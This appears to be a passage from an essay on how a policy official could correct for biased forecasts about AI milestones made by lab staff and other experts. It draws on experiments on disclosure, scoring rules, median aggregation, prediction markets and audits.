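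Most AI forecasts let forecasters deny that they misreported their beliefs. If lab staff say 70% and the milestone doesn't arrive, nobody can show that they believed 50%. But an auditor with access could check a statement that the model finished nine of ten internal projects. The encouraging experiments therefore apply better to lab staff's reports of what they have observed than to the probabilities they give.

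In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure could make matters worse even when advisers had a reputation to protect. They also suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but lab staff don't compete for the official's business in that way.

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, replicated and extended the coin-jar study and found that disclosure may help when the adviser knows little more than the listener and hurt when the adviser knows far more. The second case applies to the official, who consults lab staff because they know far more. Robertson also found that disclosing a stake may hurt listeners in most cases where the adviser is not biased, presumably because they discount good advice.

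The biggest influence on how well Robertson's listeners did was whether they also had an unbiased adviser. It isn't clear who could be that adviser on AI, since most people who know the subject have some stake in it. In a study by Cain and colleagues, summarised by Loewenstein and colleagues, a second opinion helped only when the listener knew which adviser was conflicted, knew that the other was not, got both opinions at once, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

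### What listeners do with a warning

Even a blunt warning may not stop a number from influencing people. Cain describes an experiment with Moore in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population, then 281 million. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, others that it came from someone trying to push it down, and others that it was random. Their answers moved strongly towards the suggestion, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

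Cain also cites a mock-jury study in which the plaintiff proposed damages of either from $15 million to $50 million or from $50 million to $150 million. The judge told the jurors that lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively.

An official can avoid much of this by writing down an estimate before looking at the lab staff's 70%, and by using a formula chosen in advance, which subtracts the same amount however persuasive the number is. But the formula does not stop the staff from exaggerating more, which is the other half of the problem that the coin-jar experiment revealed.

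Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the person picked the worse draw. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser hadn't disclosed this interest, and 81% did if the adviser had. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and didn't want to seem to accuse the adviser of corruption.

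The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser gave people the information privately, when people chose out of the adviser's sight, and when they had time to think. So an official would do better to read the experts' interests on a form the organiser has collected than to hear them from the experts in person. The pressure is probably weaker for an official who pools dozens of anonymous forecasts than for a patient facing a doctor.

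Expert readers can also ignore disclosure. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly chose which of 838 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal would see authors' declared interests. Maderer's summary for Carnegie Mellon University (2019) reports that seeing the declarations had no effect on reviewers' ratings of the methods and conclusions, or on their recommendations, even when the authors had conflicts. Perhaps the reviewers judged that these papers were sound anyway. But attaching a list of interests to a forecast may not change how anyone reads it unless the official has also decided what to do with the list.

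### More honest than the theory predicts

In the cheap-talk model, staff who want a slightly higher number can convey only a few broad ranges. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested this by having some people send messages to others who had to choose an action. The senders revealed more about the truth, and the receivers relied more on the messages, than the model predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found much the same with Taiwanese participants in games with five and three possible states.

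One explanation is that most people think only a step or two ahead. Suppose lab staff know that the right probability is 40% and want the official to act on 45%, and that a third of them fall into each of these groups:

- The first group simply tells the truth and says 40%.
- The second expects the official to believe whatever it says, so it says 45%.
- The third expects the official to take off 5 points, so it says 50%.

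The average exaggeration is 5 points. If the official subtracts 5 points from each estimate, the results are 35%, 40% and 45%, which are right on average and typically off by about 4 points. With fully strategic staff and the same bias, the typical error was 13 points.

Real gains from this honesty may be much smaller than in the example. Cai and Wang found that people communicated more than the theory predicts, but average payoffs were very close to the predicted ones. Receivers can lose some of the benefit of senders' honesty by trusting them too much.

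Experts may also become less candid over time. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders advise one receiver, who didn't know what either sender wanted. The senders consistently exaggerated, and they exaggerated more as the experiment went on. The same could happen on a standing panel of lab staff and sceptics if the members learn how the official uses their answers. The organiser can at least check for this by comparing long-serving members' answers with those of new members.

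These experiments support the theory's broad prediction that messages convey less the further apart the two sides' interests are. But the official can't use them to estimate the size of the bias, because the participants played abstract games for small sums, while a lab employee might hold shares worth more than a house.

### Stock analysts

Stock analysts are closer to lab staff, because they are real experts whose employers gain from optimism. Their banks were often seeking business from the companies whose shares they rated. According to Cain's dissertation, analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s, and about fifty for every "sell" by the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it rated its shares "buy" or "strong buy".

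When analysts issue fifty "buy" recommendations for every "sell", an investor could sensibly read "buy" as a weak endorsement and "hold" as a warning. In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used trade size to see which investors did this. Large investors mostly did, and they discounted recommendations further when the analyst's bank had sold the company's shares to the public. Small investors mostly took recommendations literally and made no extra allowance for the bank's interest.

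So listeners can learn to correct for an adviser's stake with enough practice. Investors get that practice because they see many recommendations and find out within months how the shares did. Nobody has had that kind of practice with forecasts about superhuman AI researchers. Large investors can also afford their own research, so they may have discounted the analysts' recommendations because they knew more about the companies, rather than because they had learned to correct for the stake.

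### Fixed uplifts for public projects

Governments apply standing corrections to some biased estimates. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, has long told departments to add an "optimism bias" uplift to estimated costs. The percentages in its supplementary guidance came from a 2002 study in which the consultancy Mott MacDonald compared early estimates with final costs for 50 large public projects. The uplift for unusual civil engineering projects ranged from 6% to 66%.

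Promoters start with the highest uplift in the range and can reduce it by showing that they have controlled known causes of overruns, such as a poor business case. Each cause accounts for a set share of the uplift, and the promoter can remove some or all of that share. If a promoter with a £100 million estimate controls causes that account for half of the uplift, the uplift falls from 66% to 33% and the budget from £166 million to £133 million. This rewards good preparation, but the promoter also supplies most of the evidence for it, so the reduction can reintroduce optimism into the budget.

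Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed reference-class forecasting, a method that leaves less room for argument. The official ignores the promoter's account of why this project is different and looks at how far similar finished projects overran. Guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the Department for Transport in 2004 recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

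Later overruns are a poor test of whether such uplifts make promoters more honest. Suppose rail promoters keep estimating £100 million for projects that cost £140 million. A 40% uplift removes the overrun, although the promoters are as optimistic as before. If they instead start submitting £71 million to get a £100 million budget, the uplift brings the estimate back to about £100 million and the overrun is as large as it was before the uplift. To tell whether promoters have become more honest, a department has to keep their unadjusted estimates and compare them with final costs.

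The official should keep lab staff's original numbers for the same reason. The uplifts themselves don't transfer well to AI forecasts. Departments know what finished rail projects cost, and the estimates for them have mostly erred in the same direction. Past forecasts about AI have erred in both directions, and there are no completed transitions to superintelligence from which to calculate an uplift.

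### METR's survey and correcting twice

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable their work was because of AI. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median answer about speed was 3 times. On one of the value questions, the median estimate for March 2025 was 1.3 times and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

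METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other subgroup. They were more likely than most to know about METR's first trial, in which developers overestimated how much time AI saved them. METR lists four possible explanations for the low answers, and each implies a different way of handling those answers.

| Why METR's staff gave lower answers | What an outsider should do with them |
|---|---|
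| They knew about the earlier overestimates and corrected for them by about the right amount | Leave them alone |
| They knew about the overestimates and corrected too much | Raise them |
| They do different kinds of work | Apply whatever discount fits other respondents |
| They can't easily switch to work where AI helps most | Same |

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, applying a general discount to every respondent would correct METR's staff twice. Suppose AI makes everyone's work 1.4 times as valuable, most people say 2, and METR's staff say 1.4 because they have allowed for the usual overestimate. Most respondents have then reported a gain of 1.0 instead of 0.4, which is 2.5 times too high. Dividing every reported gain by 2.5 corrects most respondents' figure to 1.4, but it also cuts the METR staff's figure, which was already correct, to 1.16.

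Other respondents' estimates may well need to be discounted. METR examined the seven people who answered 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated. But the survey doesn't show how large the discount should be, because nobody measured the actual value of the respondents' work. The subgroups may also differ in other ways, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts were much more willing to take part.

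As far as anyone knows, METR's staff also weren't reacting to a threat to discount their answers. If the first explanation is right, they sincerely lowered their answers after hearing that people like them had overestimated. A strategic adviser who heard the same news might raise their forecast, expecting the official to have heard it too and to discount what they say. Publishing lab staff's past errors could therefore make their next forecasts better or worse, and the official would have to find out which before reusing an old correction.

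None of the studies described here told people forecasting AI that their answers would be adjusted. An organiser could easily test the effect of doing so by randomly splitting a panel into three groups and asking everyone the same questions. The first group would get no extra information, the second would hear that earlier forecasts had been too high, and the third would hear that the organiser was going to lower their answers by a stated amount. Lower answers in the second group than in the first would suggest sincere self-correction, and higher answers in the third than in the first would suggest that people were inflating their answers to compensate.

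The difficulty is finding enough lab staff. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 on a single question is about

2 × (2.8 / 0.4)² = 98

With 10 people in each group, the test would reliably detect only log-odds shifts of about 1.25 or more, such as from 50% to 78%. LEAP's launch panel had far too few lab staff for a useful test, so the companies would have to help recruit many more.

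## Making honest reports pay

A randomised test could show whether advisers inflate forecasts that they expect someone to discount, but it would not stop them. The official can only do that by changing what advisers gain from exaggerating or how much exaggeration can affect the decision. Economists and computer scientists have worked out several ways to do this, but most require information about the adviser that officials rarely have.

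### Paying for accuracy when the adviser has a stake

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster with no other stake in the forecast does best by reporting their true belief. Suppose the official pays each adviser a fixed fee and takes back s × (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the coding milestone arrives and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser who believes the probability is p and reports q expects to lose s(p − q)² + sp(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero when q = p, so the adviser loses least by reporting p.

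Now suppose the adviser would gain v dollars if the official's working probability rose from 0 to 100%, and proportionally less for a smaller rise. If the official takes the report at face value, the part of the adviser's expected payoff that depends on the report is

−s(p − q)² + v × q

This is highest when 2s(p − q) + v = 0, which gives

q = p + v/(2s)

With v = $1,000 and s = $5,000, the adviser adds 10 points, so someone who believes 60% says 70%. The scoring rule acts as the penalty in the general model of costly misreporting. An official who knows v and s can subtract the 10 points. Cutting the exaggeration to one point would take s = $50,000. An adviser who honestly says 50% would then lose $12,500 whatever the outcome, and the fixed fee would have to cover that.

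Company shares can easily outweigh such payments. Suppose an employee holds $1 million of shares, which would gain 5% if the official went from thinking the milestone impossible to thinking it certain. Then v is $50,000, and with s = $5,000 the formula adds 500 percentage points, so the employee reports 100% whatever they believe. Limiting the exaggeration to one percentage point would require s = $2.5 million, so a survey prize of a few hundred dollars is far too small to offset the incentive from the shares.

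Pooling forecasts costs nothing and weakens the incentive to exaggerate. If the official averages the probabilities of 40 lab staff, then averages the result with those of the other two groups, each employee's answer has a weight of 1/120. The employee's stake falls from $50,000 to about $417, and with s = $5,000 the exaggeration falls to 4 points. But if s is only $100, the formula still gives an exaggeration of more than 200 points. Pooling also stops helping if all 40 agree to inflate their answers, because together they have a third of the weight.

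### Cancelling the stake

Officials often act only when a forecast crosses a threshold, which makes small lies more valuable. Suppose an official will subsidise new data centres if the probability is at least 50%, and a lab employee would gain $1,000 from the subsidy. An employee who believes 45% and says 50% expects to lose 5,000 × 0.05² = $12.50 under the scoring rule and gains $1,000. The lie is profitable while the gap between belief and report is below √(1,000/5,000), or about 45 points, so such an employee will say 50% whenever they believe anything from about 5% to 50%.

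*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes reducing the adviser's payment by whatever they gain from the decision. The official pays the usual score but deducts $1,000 if the subsidy goes ahead. The deduction cancels the employee's gain from the subsidy, so only the score is left to maximize. In Boutilier's example, a mayor needs a rain forecast to decide between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that if the adviser's benefit from each decision is known, every payment that makes honesty the best policy is a proper score minus the adviser's benefit from the decision taken. The decision-maker can keep the threshold secret and just promise to make the right deduction afterwards.

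Getting anyone to accept is difficult. An employee who expects the subsidy anyway would do better to refuse and keep the $1,000. To make taking part worthwhile whatever the adviser expects, the official has to pay for unwelcome decisions instead, in this case $1,000 if there is no subsidy. With 40 employees who each have $50,000 at stake, the payments could total $2 million, and a government is unlikely to pay AI shareholders for decisions that went against them. Boutilier suggests choosing advisers whose interests match the decision-maker's or whose stakes are small, or using people who can't refuse, such as a firm's own employees.

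The official also needs to know the stake precisely. If the stake is $1,200 and the official deducts only $1,000, the remaining $200 can make it profitable to exaggerate by up to √(200/5,000), or 20 points. Without any deduction, the limit would be 49 points, so cancelling five-sixths of the stake removes less than two-thirds of the possible exaggeration. To bring the limit down to 5 points, the official would have to know the stake to within $12.50.

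Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and points out that a lie often does less damage than its size suggests. People have most reason to misreport when their belief is close to the threshold, where the official is nearly indifferent between the two decisions. This is less reassuring for a lie of 20 points than for one of 5.

### When the forecast steers the decision

Paying for accuracy can distort advice even if the adviser has no outside stake. Suppose an official will fund one of two safety programmes and score the adviser only on that one, since nobody will see how the other would have done. Programme A has a 50% chance of working and programme B is sure to fail. If the adviser reports this honestly, the official funds A and the adviser expects to lose a quarter of s. If the adviser instead says that A has no chance and B has a 1% chance, the official funds B, it fails, and the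 adviser loses almost nothing.

Boutilier credits Othman and Sandholm with the first formal treatment of forecasts used in this way. One remedy is to leave the choice partly to chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues find that honesty is strictly rewarded only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. The official could fund the more promising programme with 99% probability and the other with 1%, and count the score 100 times as heavily if the less promising one is chosen. That might be tolerable for small research grants, but no government could decide by lottery whether to permit the release of a dangerous model.

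Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the payments that work amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision-maker's project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the chosen programme works, and the official offers the first share for 1 cent, the second for 2 cents and so on up to $1. An adviser who recommends A and gives it a 50% chance of working should buy shares until the price reaches 50 cents, the expected value of a share. Buying about 50 shares therefore reveals the adviser's estimate. Recommending B would make every share worthless.

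But these payments can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how much value to expect from it. Also rewarding an honest probability of one particular outcome, such as a catastrophe, would distort the recommendation. The official also has no shares in public welfare to give the experts. Lab staff own shares in their companies, which gives them a reason to advise their chief executive well but not the official.

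Advisers may also be able to influence the event itself. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is easier to predict, so a forecaster who can affect the outcome gains by making it more certain. Suppose an employee believes the coding milestone has a 50% chance but could raise that to 95% by persuading colleagues to work on it. With s = $5,000, doing so would cut the employee's expected loss from $1,250 to about $240. The official would get an honest, accurate forecast, but the employee would gain about $1,000 on average by speeding up the development the government was worried about.

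### Forecasts that can come true early

The question "Will the milestone arrive by the end of 2028?" can be answered yes in 2027, but it can't be answered no until 2028 is over. If the official pays as soon as the answer is known, a yes may bring the money sooner. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that a forecaster who prefers earlier rewards then has a reason to overstate the probability of a yes.

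Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 20% chance in 2028, so the honest answer is 50%. A reward after 2027 is worth (1 + r) times as much to them as the same reward after 2028. The report that minimizes their expected discounted penalty is

report = (0.50 + 0.30r) / (1 + 0.30r)

If r is 0.2, the forecaster says 53%, and if r is 1, they say 62%.

To see whether people do this, Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that had a fixed date for the answer, such as whether a candidate would win an election, with 798 that could resolve early only as yes. The main analysis covers 202 people who had forecast plenty of both. The model fitted to their forecasts gives these averages.

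| How often the event happened | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, could resolve yes early |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

The difference in the bottom row is almost half a unit of log-odds, larger than most of the corrections the official has considered so far. It hardly changed when Hoga and Lehmann reweighted the questions by topic and compared each forecaster only with themselves. They also left out questions whose outcomes might not yet have been known, to avoid counting only the outcomes that came early.

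Impatience may not be the whole explanation. The formula turns 70% into 79% only if forecasters value a reward at least 60% more for coming early. Such strong impatience seems unlikely on Metaculus, where the usual reward is a reputational token and half the forecasts looked less than four months ahead.

Hoga and Lehmann argue that an ordinary error of judgement is unlikely, because forecasts were too low on questions that could resolve early only as no. But people who expect too much change would show the same pattern, since they would overrate the chance that a president resigns and underrate the chance that the president stays. The volunteers described earlier, who forecast geopolitical events, made roughly that mistake, and impatience isn't needed to explain it.

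Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies and prefer the simplest, which is to score everyone on a fixed date. The official could settle all payments in January 2029 even if the milestone arrived in 2027. This removes the financial reason to rush, but people will still praise a correct forecast on the day it comes true. Two other remedies are to offer no reward or to increase rewards over time, which requires knowing how impatient people are. The fourth is to correct the forecasts afterwards. Applying the Metaculus correction to AI would be risky, since only about 3% of the forecasts behind it concerned AI, and past forecasts of AI benchmarks were too low.

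### Rules that one adviser can't move

The official can pool the forecasts in a way that makes exaggeration useless, instead of paying for honesty. In the example, lab staff say 70%, outside experts 30% and superforecasters 15%. Here is what happens if lab staff raise their answer.

| Lab staff say | Mean | Average of log-odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 36% | 30% |
| 99% | 48% | 66% | 30% |

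*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies, under certain conditions, all the rules that give advisers nothing to gain by misreporting their favourite number. Each adviser must like the result less the further it moves from their favourite in either direction. The rule must treat advisers equally and never pick a result when everyone would prefer another. The only rules that qualify are the median of the advisers' reports and variations on it in which the organiser adds fixed ballots, which must be fewer than the advisers.

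The official can use the fixed ballots to build in some scepticism. With ballots at 5% and 10%, the five numbers are 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 70%, so the median falls to 15%. Lab staff still can't raise the median by saying 99%.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, explain that other quantiles resist manipulation just as the median does, and that an organiser can choose a quantile to offset a shared bias in one direction. Suppose ten lab staff give estimates from 40% to 85% in steps of five, and past questions show that about seven in ten of their answers are too high. The official takes the third-lowest answer, 50%, instead of the median. The seven people above 50% can't raise this result by exaggerating further, whereas staff could cancel out a fixed deduction from everyone's answer by adding the same amount beforehand.

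*Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends the idea to whole probability distributions. It is aimed at events so distant or catastrophic that nobody can pay experts according to how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. When experts forecast the date of an event, the paper's simplest method takes, for each deadline, the median of their probabilities that the event will happen by then.

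| Chance of the milestone by the end of | Lab staff | Outside experts | Superforecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 70% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 90% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

These results are weaker than they sound, because the "favourite" in Moulin's theorem is the number an adviser wants the official to use, which may not be the number the adviser believes. Lab staff who believe 50% but want the official to act on 70% will say 70%, which counts as an honest report under the theorem. Taking the median removes any incentive to exaggerate further, to 99% for example, but gives them no reason to report 50%.

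A biased majority can therefore set the median. If 40 of 55 panellists want 70%, the median is 70%. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that Moulin's rules also resist manipulation by groups, but the 40 don't need to manipulate anything, because they get 70% by asking for it. Dietrich and List show that the median of a large panel converges on the truth if people judge independently and each has a less than even chance of overestimating and a less than even chance of underestimating. A panel in which most people lean the same way doesn't meet these conditions, however large it is.

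Resistance to manipulation also disappears when the official combines rules, as in the compromise suggested earlier, which takes the median within each group and then averages the log-odds of the three medians. An employee who privately wants the pooled figure to be 60% may see that it will be only 36%. If their group's median is 70%, reporting 99% instead of 60% moves them from below the median to above it and can raise the median. One person in a group of 40 won't change it much, but if the whole group reports 99%, the pooled figure rises from 36% to 66%. Using the median of the three medians would prevent that, but it would also ignore how far the lab staff's view is from everyone else's, even if they really have seen an unreleased model pass the milestone.

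Linked questions cause a further problem. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance that the milestone arrives and the chance of a serious accident if it does, then multiply the two to get the chance of both.

| | Milestone arrives | Accident, if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Expert B | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Expert C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 12% |

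Each expert is consistent, but the medians aren't, because half of 50% is 25%, not 12%. The official could calculate the last column from the first two medians and use 25%. But then expert A, who thinks the combined risk is only 8%, can lower the result to 10% by claiming that the milestone is impossible, which lowers the first median to 20%. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities are linked in this way, no rule can always give consistent answers, treat experts and opinions even-handedly, and prevent manipulation. It is safest to take the median of the experts' estimates of the one number that the decision depends on.

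### Advisers on opposite sides

An official could also invite advisers with opposing interests and let them expose each other's biases. Averaging their answers cancels those biases only if their stakes happen to match. If lab staff have $1,000 riding on a higher number and a sceptic has $400 riding on a lower one, then in the scoring example the staff add 10 points and the sceptic subtracts 4, so the average is still 3 points too high.

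Rivalry between advisers works best when they can hide facts but can't forge them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker can then learn the truth from interested parties if, whatever the truth is, one of them gains by revealing it. For example, if a company reports only the nine projects that its model completed, a critic will report the twenty that it failed. But the critic has to know about those failures, and usually only the company does.

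If two employees saw the same test, the official can ask each to report the result privately and delay the model's release if the reports differ. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) analyse this kind of check in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*. If both employees dislike a delay more than the consequences of the truth, neither gains by being the only one to lie. The official doesn't have to work out who lied, but needs a response that hurts a liar whatever the test showed.

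This check works only if both experts have the same evidence. Lab staff who say 70% and outside experts who say 30% may both be sincere, and punishing them for disagreeing would only teach them to agree. Two employees can also agree on a false story beforehand. Even in theory, honest reporting is only one possible outcome, and uninformative advice is another.

Atakan and colleagues find a subtler limit when the experts choose which test to run. In their main example, a claim starts with a 45% chance of being true, and the experts prefer a test that moves the decision-maker's estimate to either 30% or 60%. They would report the result of that test truthfully, but not the result of a test that showed for certain whether the claim was true, because the decision-maker's best response to certainty is the one the experts like least. An AI company could likewise report honestly on a test it chose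 for being inconclusive.

Krishna and Morgan showed in 2001 that two perfectly informed experts can reveal the whole truth if they report simultaneously, but not if one reports after the other, according to a summary by Atakan and colleagues. So it is better to collect written answers from both sides on the same day than to ask the sceptic to reply to the lab. In 2002, Battaglini showed that a decision-maker facing a question with several parts can consult different experts about different parts. For example, an employee whose share value depends on the capability forecast may have no reason to bias an estimate of how long a safety test takes.

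The official can also easily misjudge which experts have opposing interests. A lab employee selling a product and a safety researcher warning about it may both benefit if the official expects rapid progress. Their agreement would then look like confirmation from rivals, even though both had skewed their forecasts in the same direction.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market makes people pay to move a forecast. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the coding milestone arrives by the end of 2028, and it trades at 36 cents. An employee who has seen strong internal results and thinks the milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by then expects to make 34 cents on each contract. Their buying pushes the price up, and the official learns something from the price without knowing who bought or why.

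An employee with a stake in the official's forecast might keep buying above 70 cents and treat the losses as a cost of lobbying. In one common design, each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and receives the difference between the two scores. If the score is quadratic, pushing the forecast past one's true belief costs s(p − q)², so the temptation is the same as with the direct payment. In a market, somebody else can profit by pushing the price back, but that person has to know the price is wrong, which is unlikely if only lab staff have seen the model.

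Long waits also make the price a less precise measure of what traders believe. Suppose money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and a trader thinks the milestone has a 70% chance of arriving within two years. To that trader, a contract that pays $1 in two years if the milestone arrives is worth 63.5 cents today, and the opposite contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't, is worth about 27 cents. The trader therefore has no reason to trade when the first contract's price is between 63.5 and 73 cents, unless the market pays interest on deposits.

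Lab staff could add more information to a market than anyone else, but they are the least free to trade in it. An employee who trades on an unreleased test result would normally break a duty of confidentiality and might also break insider-trading law. These rules protect other traders, who might leave if they kept losing to insiders. But if staff stay away, the price mostly reflects what outsiders already know, and the official doesn't get the inside information the market was meant to provide.

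Some employees can also decide the outcome. A manager who has bet against the milestone could hold back a release until January 2029. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that experts advising on a project should not be allowed to sell its shares short, because they would then profit if it went badly. But a public market in AI milestones relies on people being able to bet on either side.

A company could run a market among its own staff and give the official only the price. That would keep the underlying test results secret and prevent staff from trading against the public. The company would still see the price first and could withhold an unwelcome one, so it would have to commit to publishing on fixed dates. Staff who own shares in the company would still have a reason to push the market's price up, and no outsiders would be trading to push it back down.

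### Checking facts instead of collecting opinions

Auditors can check what a model did but not what an employee believed, so the official can sometimes ask for measurements instead of opinions. For example, the official could ask what share of 50 projects a model finished without help, rather than whether it is close to doing an engineer's job. The company should register the full list of projects before the test starts. A company that registers 29 projects and completes nine then has to report 31%, and can't report only the nine successes.

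Random checks make false statements expensive. If a false claim is worth $50,000 to a company and an auditor checks one claim in ten, the fine for a lie must be above $500,000 for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Checking half the claims would lower that to $100,000. This assumes that a check always finds the lie, which is reasonable for a count of projects but not for a judgement about how much a model contributed to each one.

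Measurement also has weaknesses. Faulty tests made models look less capable on SWE-bench Verified, and METR struggled to measure uplift when developers refused to work without AI. A company that knows which test the official relies on can also train its model for that test. Even a perfect measurement of today's model doesn't give the probability that a future one will pass, so the official still needs forecasts, though they will start from better evidence.

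Outside reviewers can examine claims that a company would not let the public check. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey found problems with the wording and follow-up that readers could not see from the published count of 0 of 16. In September 2026, Dario Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

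Embedded evaluators could help with forecasts in ways that a visiting reviewer can't. They could watch tests as they happen, ask staff the official's question in private, and check whether the projects a company describes are typical. They could also keep the staff's original forecasts and score them later, which would start to fill the gap in lab staff's track record. How much of this happens depends on who pays the evaluators, what they may see, and whether they can publish without the company's permission. An evaluator who needs the company's goodwill to keep the job also has a conflict of interest, and after a few years inside may come to share the staff's assumptions.

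The law can also produce a record of forecasts. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories must sort the most serious risks into tiers and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, including ones made with other companies. Signatories must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

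This is close to what the official needs, because it gets companies to put dates on specific events. But predicting an early date invites scrutiny, so a company may give a later date than it expects, while giving investors an earlier one. Comparing the two forecasts would help reveal these biases if both covered the same event. If companies base their estimates on each other's surveys, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks. And a company has some control over when it develops or releases a model, so an accurate date may reflect its planning more than its skill at forecasting.

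### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | If the bias is sincere | If the official knows the stake | If the official doesn't know the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rule | Encourages care and builds an error record, but doesn't remove the bias | The official can subtract the exaggeration, unless the answer has hit 100% | The official can't separate exaggeration from belief |
| Payment that offsets the stake | No effect | Makes honesty the best policy, possibly at great expense | Leaves room for large lies even after a small error about the stake |
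| Median or other quantile | A well-chosen quantile can offset a lean seen in past answers | One adviser can't gain by exaggerating, but may report the number they want, not the one they believe | Same, and a biased majority still wins |
| Advisers with opposed interests | Fails if both sides make the same mistake | Can reveal facts that both sides know, if they report separately and at the same time | The supposed rivals may want the same answer |
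| Prediction market | Other traders can correct it if they know better | Manipulation costs money, and informed traders can reverse it | Same, but few people outside the labs may be informed |
| Measurement and outside checks | Corrects mistaken claims about the present, but not forecasts | Deters false claims if checks are frequent and penalties exceed the gain | The official can't tell how large the penalties need to be, but checks still expose false claims |
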